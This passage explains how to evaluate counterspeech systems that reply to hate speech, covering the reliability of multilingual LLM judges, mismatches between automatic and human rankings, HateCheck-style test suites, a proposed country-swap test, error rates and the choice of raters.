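The evidence for using LLMs as judges is weaker outside English. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how consistently models judge in different languages. GPT-4o, the most consistent, scored at best 0.54 for consistency on yes-or-no questions and 0.32 on grades. A model trained specially on many languages had no clear advantage. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 computing papers that mention such judges, but only 33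 that used them in multilingual settings or for languages with little data. Many of the 33 used a single judge and relied on it too heavily. LLM judges are most tempting in languages with few human experts, which are often the languages where the judges are least consistent.

These studies compare languages, but a judge can fail on a country even if it handles the language perfectly. It might process Mexican Spanish correctly and still rate replies by American standards, just as early models' labels for hate speech matched American labels best. A developer can check this by having people in the country rate a few hundred replies. If the judge's ratings match theirs about as closely as theirs match each other's, it can score the rest.

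### When automatic and human rankings diverge

Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity recommend having people or models judge each reply in context, in addition to scoring it automatically. *Contextualized Counterspeech* (Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues, 2024), in which Llama 2 answered toxic comments from American political forums, shows how much difference this can make. The researchers first scored 36 versions of the system automatically on qualities such as readability, variety and similarity to the commenter's style. They combined these scores into one ranking and chose seven versions for people to rate, including some of the best and worst. One group of 2,444 people saw only the comment and the reply, while another 2,353 also saw the previous message and a summary of the commenter's history.

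Seven versions make 21 pairs, and two rankings can be compared by counting the pairs they put in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The two groups of people ordered 17 of the 21 pairs the same way (τ = 0.62). The automatic ranking agreed with the first group on 10 pairs (τ = −0.05) and with the second on only 6 (τ = −0.43). The automatic measures were clearly no help in finding the replies that people preferred. This doesn't prove that they favour the replies people like less, because a random ranking would agree with the second group on 6 or fewer pairs about 12% of the time. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, the 2026 extension of the study, replaced ROUGE with BERTScore, and the resulting ranking agreed with the second group on only 3 pairs.

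The extension also examined what had gone wrong. One version, trained on counterspeech and ordinary Reddit conversations, had excellent automatic scores, but the researchers' software found no request to the commenter, appeal to a norm or opening instruction in 91% of its replies, and about 9% of its replies were toxic. It had apparently learned to join the argument instead of objecting to the abuse.

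The human ratings have weaknesses too. Raters agreed very little, and they were guessing how persuasive a reply would be to someone else. They also rated only the 20 most typical replies from each version, so they saw none of the toxic ones. A test of local fit that used only typical replies could miss a rare but damaging made-up claim.

In this study, "context" meant the forum, the conversation and the user, not the country. But raters who saw the conversation generally gave higher marks, especially to the weaker versions, so how much raters know about the setting affects their marks. People who rate a reply for Peru should at least see that the comment appeared under a Peruvian newspaper's post.

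### Testing for particular mistakes

Functional test suites for hate speech detectors are collections of short messages that each test one ability. HateCheck, the original English suite, includes tests of whether a detector can distinguish a slur from its reclaimed use, or a hateful statement from someone's objection to it. Multilingual HateCheck covers ten other languages, and SGHateCheck adapts the approach to Singapore, with messages in Singlish, Malay, Mandarin and Tamil. The pass rate for each ability shows developers what to fix, which an average rating doesn't. For example, a detector with a good overall score may fail almost every test of reclaimed slurs.

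In their 2024 survey, Bonaldi and colleagues call for similar suites for counterspeech. These are harder to build because a message to a detector has one correct label, while a hateful message has many acceptable replies. A test would therefore have to specify what every acceptable reply must do or avoid. For local fit, it could include cases like these:

| Message | What the system should do |
|---|---|
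| An Ecuadorian tells a friend to go and "fregar" | not reply |
| A Dutch user doesn't want Mexicans in his street | object without bringing up laziness |
| A French user claims that Muslims are taking over | give no figure from a French census |
| An Italian wants Judaism banned | cite no foreign law as if it applied in Italy |
| A German posts the caption about New Year in Cologne | recognise what it refers to |

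Pairs of tests would be particularly useful. For example, the message about banning Judaism could appear under an American news story and, with equivalent wording, under an Italian one. A reply that relies on the First Amendment would pass the American test and fail the Italian one, while a plain denunciation would pass both. A program could check some conditions, such as whether a reply mentions a census, but local people would have to check the rest.

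Developers could train a system to pass a published suite without otherwise improving it, much as a team can search for replies that JudgeLM scores highly. Keeping some of the tests secret would help. Someone would also have to update the tests, because one based on what "tugeges" meant in Kenya in 2022 would have been wrong by 2025.

### The country-swap test

Functional tests only catch mistakes that somebody has thought of. A country-swap test could show more broadly whether readers value local replies. Writers in Mexico and Spain would answer the same 50 hateful messages, each for their own country. People in both countries would then rate all the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing where each was written. They would imagine that the message had appeared on a page in their own country.

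Here are two possible results, with invented numbers:

| | Case 1: Mexican raters | Case 1: Spanish raters | Case 2: Mexican raters | Case 2: Spanish raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies for Mexico | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Replies for Spain | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

In both cases, Spaniards prefer the replies for Spain. But in case 2 Mexicans prefer them too, so the Spanish writers are probably just better. The benefit of localisation is the average of how much each country's readers prefer the replies for their own country, calculated as in the proposed field trial but with ratings instead of deletions. In case 1 this is ½ × (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.6 points. In case 2 it is ½ × (−0.4 + 0.4) = 0. Statisticians call this effect an interaction, because the difference in ratings between the replies depends on the reader's country.

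The number of messages matters as much as the number of raters. One badly chosen joke can ruin a reply for every rater, and asking another thousand people about that reply won't show how the others would do. It is safest to calculate the benefit for each message and then average the results. With 50 messages and a standard deviation of 1.5 points across them, the standard error would be 1.5/√50, or about 0.21, so an average benefit of 0.6 points would be unlikely to be due to chance.

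Like the field trial, the test needs generic replies for comparison. The local replies in case 1 average 4.3 with readers in their own country, but they are worth the extra work only if generic ones score lower. Since Mexicans may mark down a reply written for Spain just because it uses "vosotros", raters should answer separate questions about whether a reply sounds local, seems relevant to their country and is convincing.

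### Facts, innocent messages and the worst-served country

Readers may miss false statistics, so someone who knows the country should check that each factual claim is true, current and about the right place. The share of replies without any error is a better figure to report than the share of correct claims. If 95% of claims are correct and each reply makes three, about 86% of replies (0.95³) will have no errors and one in seven will contain at least one.

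A test also needs harmless messages. All 400 messages in the shared task were hateful, so a system that rebuked everybody would have lost no points. The harmless messages should include difficult cases, such as reclaimed slurs and everyday words that resemble a slur. A developer can then report how many harmless messages the system answered and how many hateful ones it missed. The first number is particularly important because hate speech is rare in ordinary traffic.

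Results should be reported for each country, since an average can hide a failure. The shared task provides an example with languages. Moscato and colleagues submitted one set of replies written directly in each language and another written in English and then translated. The organisers' scores imply that these earned the following shares of the points available:

| Replies | English | Spanish | Italian | Basque | Average |
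|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written directly in each language | 90% | 87% | 86% | 16% | 70% |
| Written in English, then translated | 83% | 81% | 79% | 86% | 82% |

The first set came top in three languages and second to last in Basque. MilaNLP still appears second in Basque because the official ranking used each team's best entry in each language. A Basque charity that installed the version that won in the other three languages would have got one of the worst systems for Basque. The translated version was the better choice for serving all four languages, as its lowest score was 79%.

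### Who should rate the replies?

In their survey, Bonaldi and colleagues recommend diverse raters, including people who can identify with bystanders or with those who write hate speech. These groups can answer different questions, so averaging their ratings would lose information.

Members of the target group can best judge whether a reply is condescending or might make things worse for them. If a Muslim woman who wears a headscarf objects to a reply saying that most Muslim women in France don't wear one, a high rating from the majority shouldn't override her objection. Members of the group will also disagree among themselves. Because the work exposes them to abuse about themselves, they should be paid, have breaks and be free to stop.

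Bystanders are usually the largest audience for a reply, and they can say whether it convinces them and sounds local. Test participants should come from different regions and political camps. If everyone who volunteers already sympathises with the target group, the test will mostly show which replies please people who already agree with the message.

People who write hate speech are the hardest to survey about replies to it. They may refuse, or give every reply the lowest mark because they reject its point. A high mark from them could even be a bad sign, if they gave it because the reply conceded half of the prejudice. They can still say whether they understood a reply or felt insulted by it, but what they post afterwards is better evidence of its effect than their ratings.

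For the charity in Lima, the target group is Venezuelans who live in Peru, because people in Caracas may never have heard what Peruvians say about Venezuelans. The bystanders are Peruvians who read the newspaper's page, including those worried about their jobs.
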